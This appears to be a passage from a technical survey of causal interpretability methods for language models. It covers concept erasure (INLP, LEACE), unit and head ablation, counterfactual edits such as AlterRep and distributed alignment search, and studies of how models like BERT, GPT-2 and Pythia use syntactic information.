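In these tests BERT's input included the word it had to output, so its 94% accuracy mostly reflects how well it copies a word. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with each target word masked, as in BERT's training. Accuracy before any erasure was now about 57%. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33.28%, compared with 54.55% for the random control, and erasing named-entity labels lowered it to 48.39%, compared with 56.88%. Erasing phrase boundaries now had a small effect of about one point. The dependency test failed because INLP removed 820 directions from a 768-dimensional space, so nothing remained, and accuracy was 4.67% after both the erasure and its control.

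Erasing coarse part-of-speech information mostly hurt BERT's prediction of function words. Accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%, and on verbs from 47% to 35%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and", "of" and "a" turned into "rotate", "say" and "final". They also ran a part-of-speech tagger on BERT's output at 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark. BERT put a noun or verb in 200 of these positions before the erasure and in 3,982 after it. This is good evidence that word class plays a specific role in BERT's predictions, since general damage would not obviously push function words towards nouns and verbs.

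Erasing a single distinction had much smaller effects. Erasing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered masked-word accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Erasing the distinction between nouns and all other words lowered it only to 55.79%, just below the random controls (56.05% to 56.49%).

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and let the later ones run on the edited vectors. When the target word was masked, erasing coarse part of speech reduced performance most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Erasing phrase starts had the most effect at layers 5 and 7, and erasing phrase ends at layer 6. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries midway through its computation and stop using them by the end, which the test on the last layer could not detect. When the input contained the target word, erasing coarse part of speech caused the largest loss, 41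 points, at layer 11. This result conflicts with an influential account, based on probes, that BERT processes parts of speech in early layers and more abstract properties in later ones.

Results from earlier layers are harder to interpret because later layers can rebuild what INLP removed. With the target word visible, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse tags from one of the first seven layers and then probed the layers above. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points below normal. If the edited vector still encodes the word "the", for example, later layers can use it to recover the determiner tag. Recovery was much poorer when the word was masked. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42% accuracy, hardly better than always guessing the most common tag.

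### The same experiment with gentler erasers

The main weakness of the original study was the number of directions INLP removed. In 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two sets of part-of-speech tags and the dependency labels, the three properties they could obtain data for. They compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which removed at most a few dozen directions. The table gives BERT's word accuracy when the target word is visible, with the matching random control in brackets.

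| Property erased | INLP, % | Mean projection, % | LEACE, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine tags, so by the study's own standard INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses either. The original finding for fine tags did not replicate. INLP needed 765 directions, compared with 585 in the original study, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy to 4.86%, compared with 56.47% originally. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to chance factors in training INLP's classifiers, which affect how many rounds INLP needs.

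The random control may also have removed more dimensions than the erasure it was meant to match. INLP's successive directions can overlap. In the masked version of the experiment, its 738 directions for dependency labels removed only 425 independent dimensions from the data. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so 738 of them would remove nearly the whole space.

Mean projection and LEACE avoid the problem because removing a few dozen random directions barely lowers BERT's accuracy. After LEACE, accuracy was 23 points below the random control for fine tags, 7 points below for dependency labels and 4 points below for coarse tags. With the target word masked, the gaps were 19, 8 and 6 points. The gold labels restored accuracy to 96.5–97% for all three properties. The edited vectors stayed close to the originals, with cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.95.

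The original conclusion that BERT uses this information still holds, but the effect is far smaller. Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowers BERT's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 87 with INLP, so most of the original drop came from the loss of other information. Dependency labels had seemed to matter most, but with LEACE the fine part-of-speech tags matter much more. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because INLP removed different amounts for each. How easily a probe can detect a property still doesn't indicate how much BERT relies on it. Coarse part of speech is the easiest of the three properties to detect, but erasing it lowers accuracy the least.

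The pattern across word classes also holds. LEACE lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions, left it unchanged on verbs and slightly raised it on nouns. The breakdown seems to use few examples of each class, and the figures come from a single run, so only the large differences are reliable.

LEACE's figures probably underestimate how much BERT uses parts of speech. After LEACE erased the coarse tags, BERT still output the right word 90% of the time. Since most English words usually take the same tag, the edited vectors must still have contained enough information to determine most words' parts of speech. No linear classifier with 12 outputs could recover it, but BERT's output layer has a separate output for each of tens of thousands of words and could still distinguish individual words. Neither LEACE nor INLP measures the effect exactly, because INLP removes too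 much information and LEACE may leave too much.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied LEACE to two other tasks, machine translation and semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. The experimenters erased dependency relations throughout the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input sentence. Based on the results of erasing all the relations, the paper concludes that most of the syntactic information these models use lies in linear subspaces. A linear classifier that translated single words from the edited vectors did only slightly worse than before, so the erasure had left most information about individual words intact.

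### Removing attention heads

Researchers can also remove parts of the network instead of directions in its vectors. An attention head is a component that carries information from one word's position to another, and the small version of GPT-2 has 144 of them. *Probing via Prompting* looked for the 96 heads that best supported each of five properties. It trained a prompt to make GPT-2 label the property while pruning the heads that contributed least. The experimenters then deleted the 96 essential heads and kept the other 48. GPT-2 labelled parts of speech with 93% accuracy when it had only the essential heads, compared with 2% when it had only the other 48.

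The experimenters tested how much ordinary word prediction depended on these heads by measuring GPT-2's average loss on Wikipedia text, which is higher when the model gives the actual next word a lower probability. The loss was 3.42 for the intact model and 7.21 without the part-of-speech heads. But removing 96 random heads raised it to 6.94, so more than nine-tenths of the increase had nothing to do with parts of speech. Removing the heads for other properties gave losses from 7.04 for semantic roles (who did what to whom) to 7.64 for named entities. As in BERT, the order of importance did not match the order of probe accuracy. But deleting two-thirds of the heads nearly destroys GPT-2 whichever heads they are, and small differences between badly damaged models are weak evidence about what the intact model uses.

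### Removing individual units

Smaller removals can be more informative. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They ran 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words through each model and recorded the activity of every unit (each coordinate of each layer's output). They then set to zero the 1% of units whose activity was most reliably stronger for the sentences.

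Zeroing the selected units severely damaged grammatical performance in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy on SyntaxGym, a set of syntactic tests, fell from 80.8% to 34.4%, compared with 78.0% after zeroing the same number of random units. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair a higher probability, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The effect varied between models. Zeroing 0.125% of units halved Gemma 2B's SyntaxGym score but made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B's.

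These units are clearly important, but they may not be specific to grammar. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B without these units produced "fool" over and over. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them cannot do any task given to it in words.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a different explanation, under which the experiment could give the same results even if language-selective units did not exist. Language models have a few outlier units with values up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select these outliers, and even storing their values imprecisely is enough to ruin a model. Zero is also an abnormal value for most units, so later layers may fail because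 they receive input unlike anything in training.

A study of seven newer models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4-mini, addresses part of this objection. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used half of the sentence pairs for each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena to find the 1% of units that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then tested the effect of zeroing those units on the other half. To check whether the method simply favoured units with extreme values, they repeated the search after splitting grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups. If it did, it should have kept finding the same units, but the units from two such searches overlapped by only 1%, compared with 63 to 95% for real grammatical contrasts.

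When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the selected units, accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect also exceeded the random control when they set units to their average value instead. The drop in accuracy varied widely across models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. How consistently a phenomenon activated the same units did not predict how much accuracy fell when they were removed. Similarly, probe accuracy did not predict the effect of erasure in BERT.

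A small effect may be due to other copies of the same information in the model. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that separates function words from content words. Disabling that unit changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy and argues for projecting out directions instead, which removes a feature from all the units that carry it. In the bilingual models of *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating grammar units lowered BLiMP accuracy by only about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. The paper points to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a missing one.

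The most selective result comes from much larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs whose two members had different correct answers. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons in the MLP layers contributed most to the difference. They then ran the model on another task and set these neurons to the values they would have had on the other member of the pair.

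Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points on average, and on reasoning tasks by less than half a point. The models then produced text with syntactic and morphological errors, but their reasoning remained largely intact. This is very different from the general collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues observed. The intervention explains part of the difference, because the replacement values came from another well-formed input and so were close to normal. But Han and colleagues found similar results when they used zeros or averages. The choice of neurons probably matters too, since comparing "the key is" with "the keys are" picks out far more specific differences than comparing sentences with strings of made-up words.

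## Rewriting a property to a different value

When researchers erase a property or disable units, they can only predict that the model will do worse, and many kinds of damage have that result. A counterfactual edit should produce a particular new output, such as "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Damage might bring the odds of "is" and "are" closer together, but it should not reliably make "is" more likely than "are".

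An edit can also correct a model's mistake, which simply damaging its states would rarely do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats such corrections as a separate kind of evidence from successful probes and from erasures that harm performance. If performance improves when researchers move the encoded value closer to the truth, the model had probably encoded the wrong value and relied on it. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a recurrent model's states towards the correct grammatical number, and its verb agreement became more accurate.

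### AlterRep

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP from a method for erasing a property into one for rewriting it, which they call AlterRep. The orthogonal directions that INLP finds, *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ, each scaled to length 1, span a subspace called the rowspace. Any representation is the sum of its nullspace part, *h*_N, which INLP keeps, and its rowspace part, which INLP deletes:

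*h* = *h*_N + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *h*) *w*ᵢ.

AlterRep also keeps *h*_N, but it rebuilds the rowspace part so that all of INLP's classifiers give the same answer:

*h*⁺ = *h*_N + α Σ |*w*ᵢ · *h*| *w*ᵢ

*h*⁻ = *h*_N − α Σ |*w*ᵢ · *h*| *w*ᵢ

Because the directions are orthogonal, the score of classifier *i* on *h*⁺ is α|*w*ᵢ · *h*|, which is positive whatever the original score's sign, and every score on *h*⁻ is negative. The formula assumes that each classifier's boundary passes through zero. With α = 1, a vector on the wrong side of a boundary is reflected across it, and a vector on the right side does not move. Setting α = 0 gives INLP's erasure, and values above 1 exaggerate the property. For example, with α = 4, a component of −0.5 along one direction becomes +2 in *h*⁺ and −2 in *h*⁻.

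### Inside or outside a relative clause

Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep on sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy", in which BERT had to choose between "is" and "are". The words "the officers love" form a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun. The missing verb is outside this clause, so it should agree with "skater". If BERT encoded the missing verb as inside the clause, the verb should agree with "officers" and be "are".

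To find the relevant directions, the experimenters generated sentences with five types of relative clause and matching sentences without one. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a classifier could not succeed just by recognizing the word. All the verbs were past-tense forms that did not show number, so the directions were unlikely to encode number as well. The experimenters used eight directions and α = 4, and edited only the vector at the gap, one layer at a time. They measured the probability BERT gave the wrong verb as a share of the total for "is" and "are".

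In the middle layers of BERT Base, marking the gap as inside the clause raised the error probability, as predicted. Editing layer 7 raised it by 14 percentage points, from 8%. Marking the gap as outside the clause, which is correct, lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences where BERT had given the wrong verb a higher probability, this edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points and made the correct verb more likely than the wrong one in up to 30% of cases. Some of BERT's agreement errors therefore seem to arise because it represents the end of the clause incorrectly.

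Neither edit had a significant effect on sentences in which both nouns had the same number, or on sentences without a relative clause. General damage would probably have caused errors in these sentences too. Edits along random directions caused only small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. At α = 8, however, errors also rose somewhat in the control sentences, perhaps because the edited vectors no longer resembled those BERT normally produces.

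Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, though less well, so BERT seems to encode clause boundaries partly in a general form and partly in forms specific to each type.

The edits had a modest effect. After the most harmful one, the average error probability was about 22%, so BERT still usually favoured the right verb. It may have other information about which noun is the subject, or eight linear directions may not capture everything it encodes about the boundary. A linear probe could classify whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the initial word vectors, but the edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers. BERT Large showed the same pattern.

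### Switching the parse of an ambiguous sentence

AlterRep, as Ravfogel and colleagues formulated it, handles properties with two values. A parse is a whole tree, so Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used a more flexible method. They trained a probe *f* to predict some aspect of the tree, such as the distance between each pair of words, and then froze it. Next they chose a target parse *p* and repeatedly adjusted the sentence's representation *z* at one layer:

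*z* ← *z* − η ∇_z *L*(*f*(*z*), *p*).

Here *L* measures how far the probe's prediction is from the target parse, and η is a small step size. This works like ordinary training, except that it updates the representation instead of the probe's weights. The experimenters stopped after 5,000 consecutive steps without improvement, then passed the edited vectors to the remaining layers.

This works with any probe that has a gradient, including nonlinear ones. But gradient descent may produce any change that moves the probe's output to the target, even one that has nothing to do with syntax. Similarly, changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can flip a classifier's output. Tucker and colleagues limited the risk by using ambiguous sentences for which both target parses were legitimate readings. They also judged each edit by the words the model then predicted, not by the probe's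 output.

Tucker and colleagues tested a large version of BERT on two kinds of sentence that can be parsed in two ways. They used 243 sentences like "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where the gap can take "were" if she saw both of them falling, or "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They also used 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the gap needs a subject such as "she" if the dog scratched the vet, but can take an adverb such as "quickly" if the vet ran. They edited the model's representation of each sentence towards each parse and compared the results.

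Edits based on a three-layer distance probe moved BERT's predictions in the expected direction. The parse that groups "the boy and the dog" together led to a higher probability for plural verbs than the other parse did, across layers 4 to 21. In the second set, the corresponding parse favoured adverbs across layers 5 to 19. Edits based on a linear distance probe had weaker effects. Edits based on a probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the top of the tree, had no consistent effect, although that probe also recovered syntax accurately. The usual objection to complex probes is weaker here, because edits to features irrelevant to BERT would have had little effect on its output.

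The same method had no clear effect on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" The parse should determine whether the answer includes the women, but the model's answers depended more on which layer the experimenters edited than on which parse they chose. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use syntax. But *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) later found an effect in a smaller question-answering BERT, using probes designed to handle redundant encodings.

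### Unfinished sentences

BERT receives the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 and most current language models process text from left to right and predict the next word from an unfinished sentence. After "Even though the band left the party", a reader can't yet know whether the band left the party or "the party" begins a new clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on". In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) asked whether GPT-2 tracks such partial structures and uses them.

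Eisape and colleagues modelled their probes on a parser that builds a dependency tree step by step. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees, and at each step it either links the top two, making one word depend on the other, or moves on to the next word. The two readings differ in whether the parser, on reaching "party", links it to "left" or leaves it free. One probe used a small neural network to choose each step, based on GPT-2's vectors for the main words of the top two trees. They then used gradients, as Tucker and colleagues had, to push GPT-2's vectors towards one reading before the next word appeared.

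In both GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL, edits based on this probe shifted the probabilities of the continuations as predicted. The effect was clearest at layer 2 of GPT-2. Editing towards the reading in which "the party" starts a new clause made matching continuations about eight times as likely on average. The paper equates this with 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20, but a factor of eight is 3 bits. Edits based on two other probe designs did not have the predicted effects, although one of those probes was better at predicting the parser's next step.

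The evidence that these edits changed only the parse is weaker. Eisape and colleagues also tested continuations that fit both readings or neither, and the effects on those were harder to interpret. They describe the effects of their edits as small in absolute terms, though significant at many layers.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tested the same ambiguity by setting individual features directly. Some features in the model detect subjects, some detect objects, and others detect the ends of clauses. The model normally treats a noun like "party" as an object. Switching the subject features on and the object features off at that noun, and adjusting the features for clause ends, made the model favour reading it as a subject. With verbs that can introduce a clause, as in "She knew the answer was wrong", the model normally expects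 the noun to be a subject, and the opposite edit reversed that preference too. Switching off the same number of random features had no effect, but this is an imperfect control because the targeted edits also switched features on.

### Replacing one word in one role

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that distinguishes them must encode which word fills which role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a formula for how networks do this and used it to edit individual words. Each word, or filler, has a vector *f* and each role has a vector *r*. Their tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is the table of numbers obtained by multiplying every entry of *f* by every entry of *r*. The representation of the sentence is then approximately

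*E* ≈ *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *W* and *b* turn the sum of the tables into a vector of the right size. McCoy and colleagues chose the list of roles themselves and learned all the numbers by fitting the formula to the network's own vectors. They did not train it to change the network's output, unlike methods that learn an edit from minimal pairs. Since the formula adds up one term per word, replacing a word means subtracting one term and adding another:

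*E*′ = *E* − *W*(*f*_old ⊗ *r*) + *W*(*f*_new ⊗ *r*).

They first applied this to seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For sentences with two clauses, each with a subject, verb and object, they took the model's vector for the full stop and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. They then edited the vector to replace one noun. The separate network usually produced the sentence with the new noun in the right place, nearly as reliably as it reproduced unedited sentences. This shows that the vector encodes words and roles in a form that an experimenter can edit piece by piece, but not that the language model uses that form, since a different network decoded the vector.

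McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS-20b produced the output itself. The tasks included making an active sentence passive and changing past tense to present, as well as arithmetic, logic and computer code. At all layers, they edited every vector that should contain information about the changed word. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the correct answer for the edited input 90% of the time on average.

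Some of these edits moved a word to a different role instead of replacing it. After one such edit, GPT-OSS treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if it were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded 98% of the time. Moving a relative clause succeeded 96% of the time, even though its verb sometimes had to change from singular to plural to agree with the new noun.

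Such an edit might only move a word to a different place in the string. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian"

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth position to the eighth, but the grammatical roles differ. If the edits only changed positions, an edit computed for one sentence should also work on the other. For pairs with prepositional phrases like "behind the tutor", edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the sentence they were meant for and at most 7% of the time on the other. For pairs with relative clauses, edits succeeded up to 61% of the time on the other sentence, so word order probably explains part of the effect for those pairs.

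The formula does not identify exactly which roles a model encodes. A richer list of roles than the model's own can fit just as well, and roles based on word position fitted the full-stop vectors better than roles based on syntax did. GPT-OSS also seems to spread information about sentence structure across the vectors of many words. When the experimenters edited only the vectors of the affected word itself, replacing that word still worked almost as well, but moving it to another role worked much less often.

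### Changing the sentence itself

After editing a vector, an experimenter can seldom be sure that only the intended property changed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) compared the text a model had written with the text it would have written after an intervention, using the same randomness to sample words. Even narrowly targeted changes to a model had wider, unwanted effects on the text.

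In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by changing the input. They worked with Spanish, where articles and adjectives must agree with their noun in gender and number. Their algorithm changes a noun, then uses the sentence's dependency tree to find the other words that must change with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", with a female programmer. The second "el" stays the same because it belongs to "código".

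Earlier studies had changed the input by filling in templates, which give experimenters tight control but produce sentences much less varied than ordinary text. Amini and colleagues instead edited real Spanish sentences from two collections. This made the edits less reliable, and a native speaker judged only 73 of 100 sampled rewrites to be correct.

The rewritten sentences showed that some probes had relied on context. Probes that predicted a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence were over 90% accurate, but their accuracy fell to around 60% when Amini and colleagues added the rewritten sentences to the test. In ordinary text, a sentence about giving birth nearly always has a feminine subject, so a probe can guess the gender from the topic. The algorithm broke this link by also producing a sentence in which a man gives birth to six babies.

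Changing the input still gives the model an ordinary sequence of words, for which it computes its own vectors. If the rewrite is correct, the only grammatical difference is the one the experimenter chose. But the change involves several words. If RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, predicts a feminine adjective in the rewritten sentence, it may be using an encoded gender for the noun, or it may be matching the article "la". The experiment measures these effects together. Editing a vector at one layer instead leaves the words unchanged and can show where in the network the property matters.

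Some properties also have no suitable rewrite. The two readings of "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran" consist of the same words, so switching between them without changing the input requires editing the model's internal state. Inanimate Spanish nouns have a fixed gender. For example, "puente" (bridge) is always masculine, and replacing it with a feminine noun would also change the meaning. Amini and colleagues therefore studied gender only in nouns for people and animals.

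The two approaches can also be combined. Amini and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's vectors for each sentence and its rewrite, then added this average to the vectors of unedited sentences. When they masked an article and switched the gender of its noun, this edit moved RoBERTa's predictions about 86% of the way to those for the real rewrite, measured by the divergence between the two distributions. Using the difference between the average vectors for masculine and feminine sentences, which also reflects differences in topic, moved them 78% of the way. For number, this second method did slightly better than the first, at 72% against 70%.

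## Swapping internal states between two sentences

To rewrite a property, researchers need an account of how the network encodes it, such as a probe's weights or a fitted formula, and a wrong account gives a bad edit. An interchange intervention avoids this by copying a state from the network's run on one sentence, the source, into its run on another, the base. With "The keys to the cabinet" as the base and "The key to the cabinet" as the source, the experiment has four steps:

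1. Run the model on the source and store one internal state, such as the vector at the subject noun after layer 5.
2. Run the model on the base up to the same layer and position.
3. Replace the base's vector with the stored one and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from an ordinary run on the base, to see whether the output has moved towards the source's.

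Some swaps are uninformative because their results are known in advance. After the last layer, the vector at the final word alone determines the prediction, so copying it always transfers the source sentence's prediction. Before the first layer, the vectors for "cabinet" are identical in the two sentences, so swapping them has no effect. In the layers between, researchers repeat the swap at every layer and position to trace how the information gets from the subject to the verb.

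Copying a whole vector also transfers everything else that differs between the two sentences. "Key" and "keys" differ in number, but also in frequency and typical context. To isolate number, the experimenter has to swap only part of the vector.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians developed causal mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Here the cause is the sentence, the effect is the choice of verb, and the swapped state is a possible mediator between them. Let *Y* be the log-odds of "are" over "is". The total effect is the change in *Y* when the whole sentence changes from base to source. The indirect effect, which an interchange intervention measures, is the change when the model runs on the base but the mediator takes its value from the source. The direct effect, which covers every route that bypasses the mediator, is the change when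 the model runs on the source but the mediator keeps its value from the base.

Suppose *Y* is 3 for the plural base and −3 for the singular source, a total effect of −6. If inserting the source's state into the base run lowers *Y* to −1, the indirect effect is −4. If a run on the source with the base's state gives *Y* = 1, the direct effect is −2. Here the two effects add up to the total, but in a nonlinear network they often don't. Suppose a model stores the subject's number in two places and outputs "are" if either is plural. Making one place singular during a run on the plural base changes nothing, so the indirect effect is zero. Keeping that place plural during a run on the singular source still gives "are", so the direct effect is also zero, even though changing the whole sentence changes the verb to "is". With a singular base and a plural source, both effects would equal the total.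 It is therefore worth swapping in both directions before concluding that a state does not matter.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also use swaps to test a hypothesis about the whole computation. In causal abstraction, the hypothesis is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. For agreement, the algorithm might compute the subject's number from the sentence and then use it to choose the verb form. The experimenter runs the algorithm on the base, replacing the variable "subject number" with its value for the source, and makes the same swap in the network on the state that supposedly encodes this variable. If the two outputs match for every pair of sentences, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this theory as a common framework for activation patching, causal mediation, concept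 erasure and several other methods.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Good sentence pairs distinguish between rival algorithms. For example, with "The keys to the cabinets" as the base and "The key to the cabinets" as the source, an algorithm that uses the subject's number predicts that the swap will change "are" to "is", while one that uses the nearest noun's number predicts no change. Pairs with plural subjects but different nouns are also useful, because swapping only number should leave "are" in place.

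A high score may not show how the network encodes the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions even if this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate group of neurons. This is often too strict, because networks tend to spread a property over many neurons and use each neuron for several properties.

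### Learning which direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) relaxes the requirement by looking for directions instead of neurons. In its simplest form it swaps a single direction *a*, a vector of length 1. If *b* is the base's representation and *s* the source's, the edited representation is

*b*′ = *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*.

In a two-dimensional example, *b* = (1, 2), *s* = (4, 2) and *a* = (0.6, 0.8). The base's value along *a* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the source's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The difference is 1.8, so the formula adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44), which gives *b*′ = (2.08, 3.44). The edited vector has the source's value of 4 along *a* and keeps the base's value of −0.4 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6).

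DAS finds *a* by gradient descent. It starts from a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs, and adjusts *a* to make the source's verb more likely, without changing the model's weights. Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the model's output. For variables that need several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole space, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, and rotates back. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap.

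The original paper on the method, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reports perfect matches on two tasks: judging whether objects are equal and judging whether one word entails another. But the entailment representation consisted of smaller representations that identified the individual words. The network might therefore have encoded only which words it was comparing, even though an algorithm with a variable for entailment had matched it on every swap. The equality representation did not split up in this way.

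### Comparing methods on 29 grammatical tasks

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested how well DAS and six other methods find directions that control a model's grammar. They turned 28 tests based on SyntaxGym into templates that generate many minimal pairs, and added a task on pronoun gender. Both sentences in a pair are grammatical but call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the tasks rose with model size, from 62% to 89%.

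For each task, Arora and colleagues found a direction at every layer and sentence position using 400 examples, then swapped along it in 100 new ones. They measured the effect with a log odds-ratio:

odds = log [ *p*(*y*_b) / *p*(*y*_s) × *p*′(*y*_s) / *p*′(*y*_b) ],

where *y*_b is the word that suits the base, *y*_s the word that suits the source, and *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. If "is" is four times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is four times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is log(4 × 4), or about 2.8. A score of 0 means no effect. For the overall score, they took the best position at each layer and averaged over layers.

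DAS trains on the model's output, so it might succeed even when there is no mechanism to find. To check this, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the two correct next words with unrelated ones, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give", and used DAS to find new directions for these words. As before, the control gap is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

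| Method | Odds, Pythia 14M | Control gap, 14M | Odds, Pythia 1B | Control gap, 1B | Odds, Pythia 6.9B | Control gap, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in class means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| *k*-means clustering | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
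| Principal component | 0.48 | 0.54 | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS scores far higher than probes on the odds alone. In Pythia 1B, its average score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 46,000, compared with about 39 for a probe's direction. But probes score higher than DAS on the control gap in every model with at least 160 million parameters. (A gap can exceed the odds because some swaps made the arbitrary target word less likely.) Much of the advantage of DAS therefore seems to come from its training objective. The results for probes are good evidence that these models use what the probes detect, because a probe's training never involves the model's output, yet swapping along its direction still changes the grammar of the next word.

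Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to separate two classes, hardly beat random directions. It computes the direction Σ⁻¹*d*, which LEACE uses to detect a property but not to edit it. The swap formula uses the same direction *a* for both, and a direction that separates the classes well may be a bad one to edit along. The estimate of Σ may also have been poor, because there were only 400 examples and up to thousands of dimensions.

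Arora and colleagues then used DAS on copies of Pythia 1B saved at different points in training to follow how it learned two constructions. The first involves "any", which needs a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" needs "some". In the fully trained model, information about the negation moves from the first word to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. At training step 1,000, swaps worked mainly at the first word and at "landed", the last word before the prediction. The word "has" had become important by step 2,000, and "that" by step 3,000.

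The second construction involves a gap. In "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", the word "who" fills the role of the missing noun at the end, so the sentence can end there. With "that" instead of "who", the sentence needs another word, such as "him". By training step 2,000, swaps worked at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the last word. They worked at the main verb only after step 10,000. For both constructions, the model seems to have learned a fairly direct route first and added intermediate positions later.

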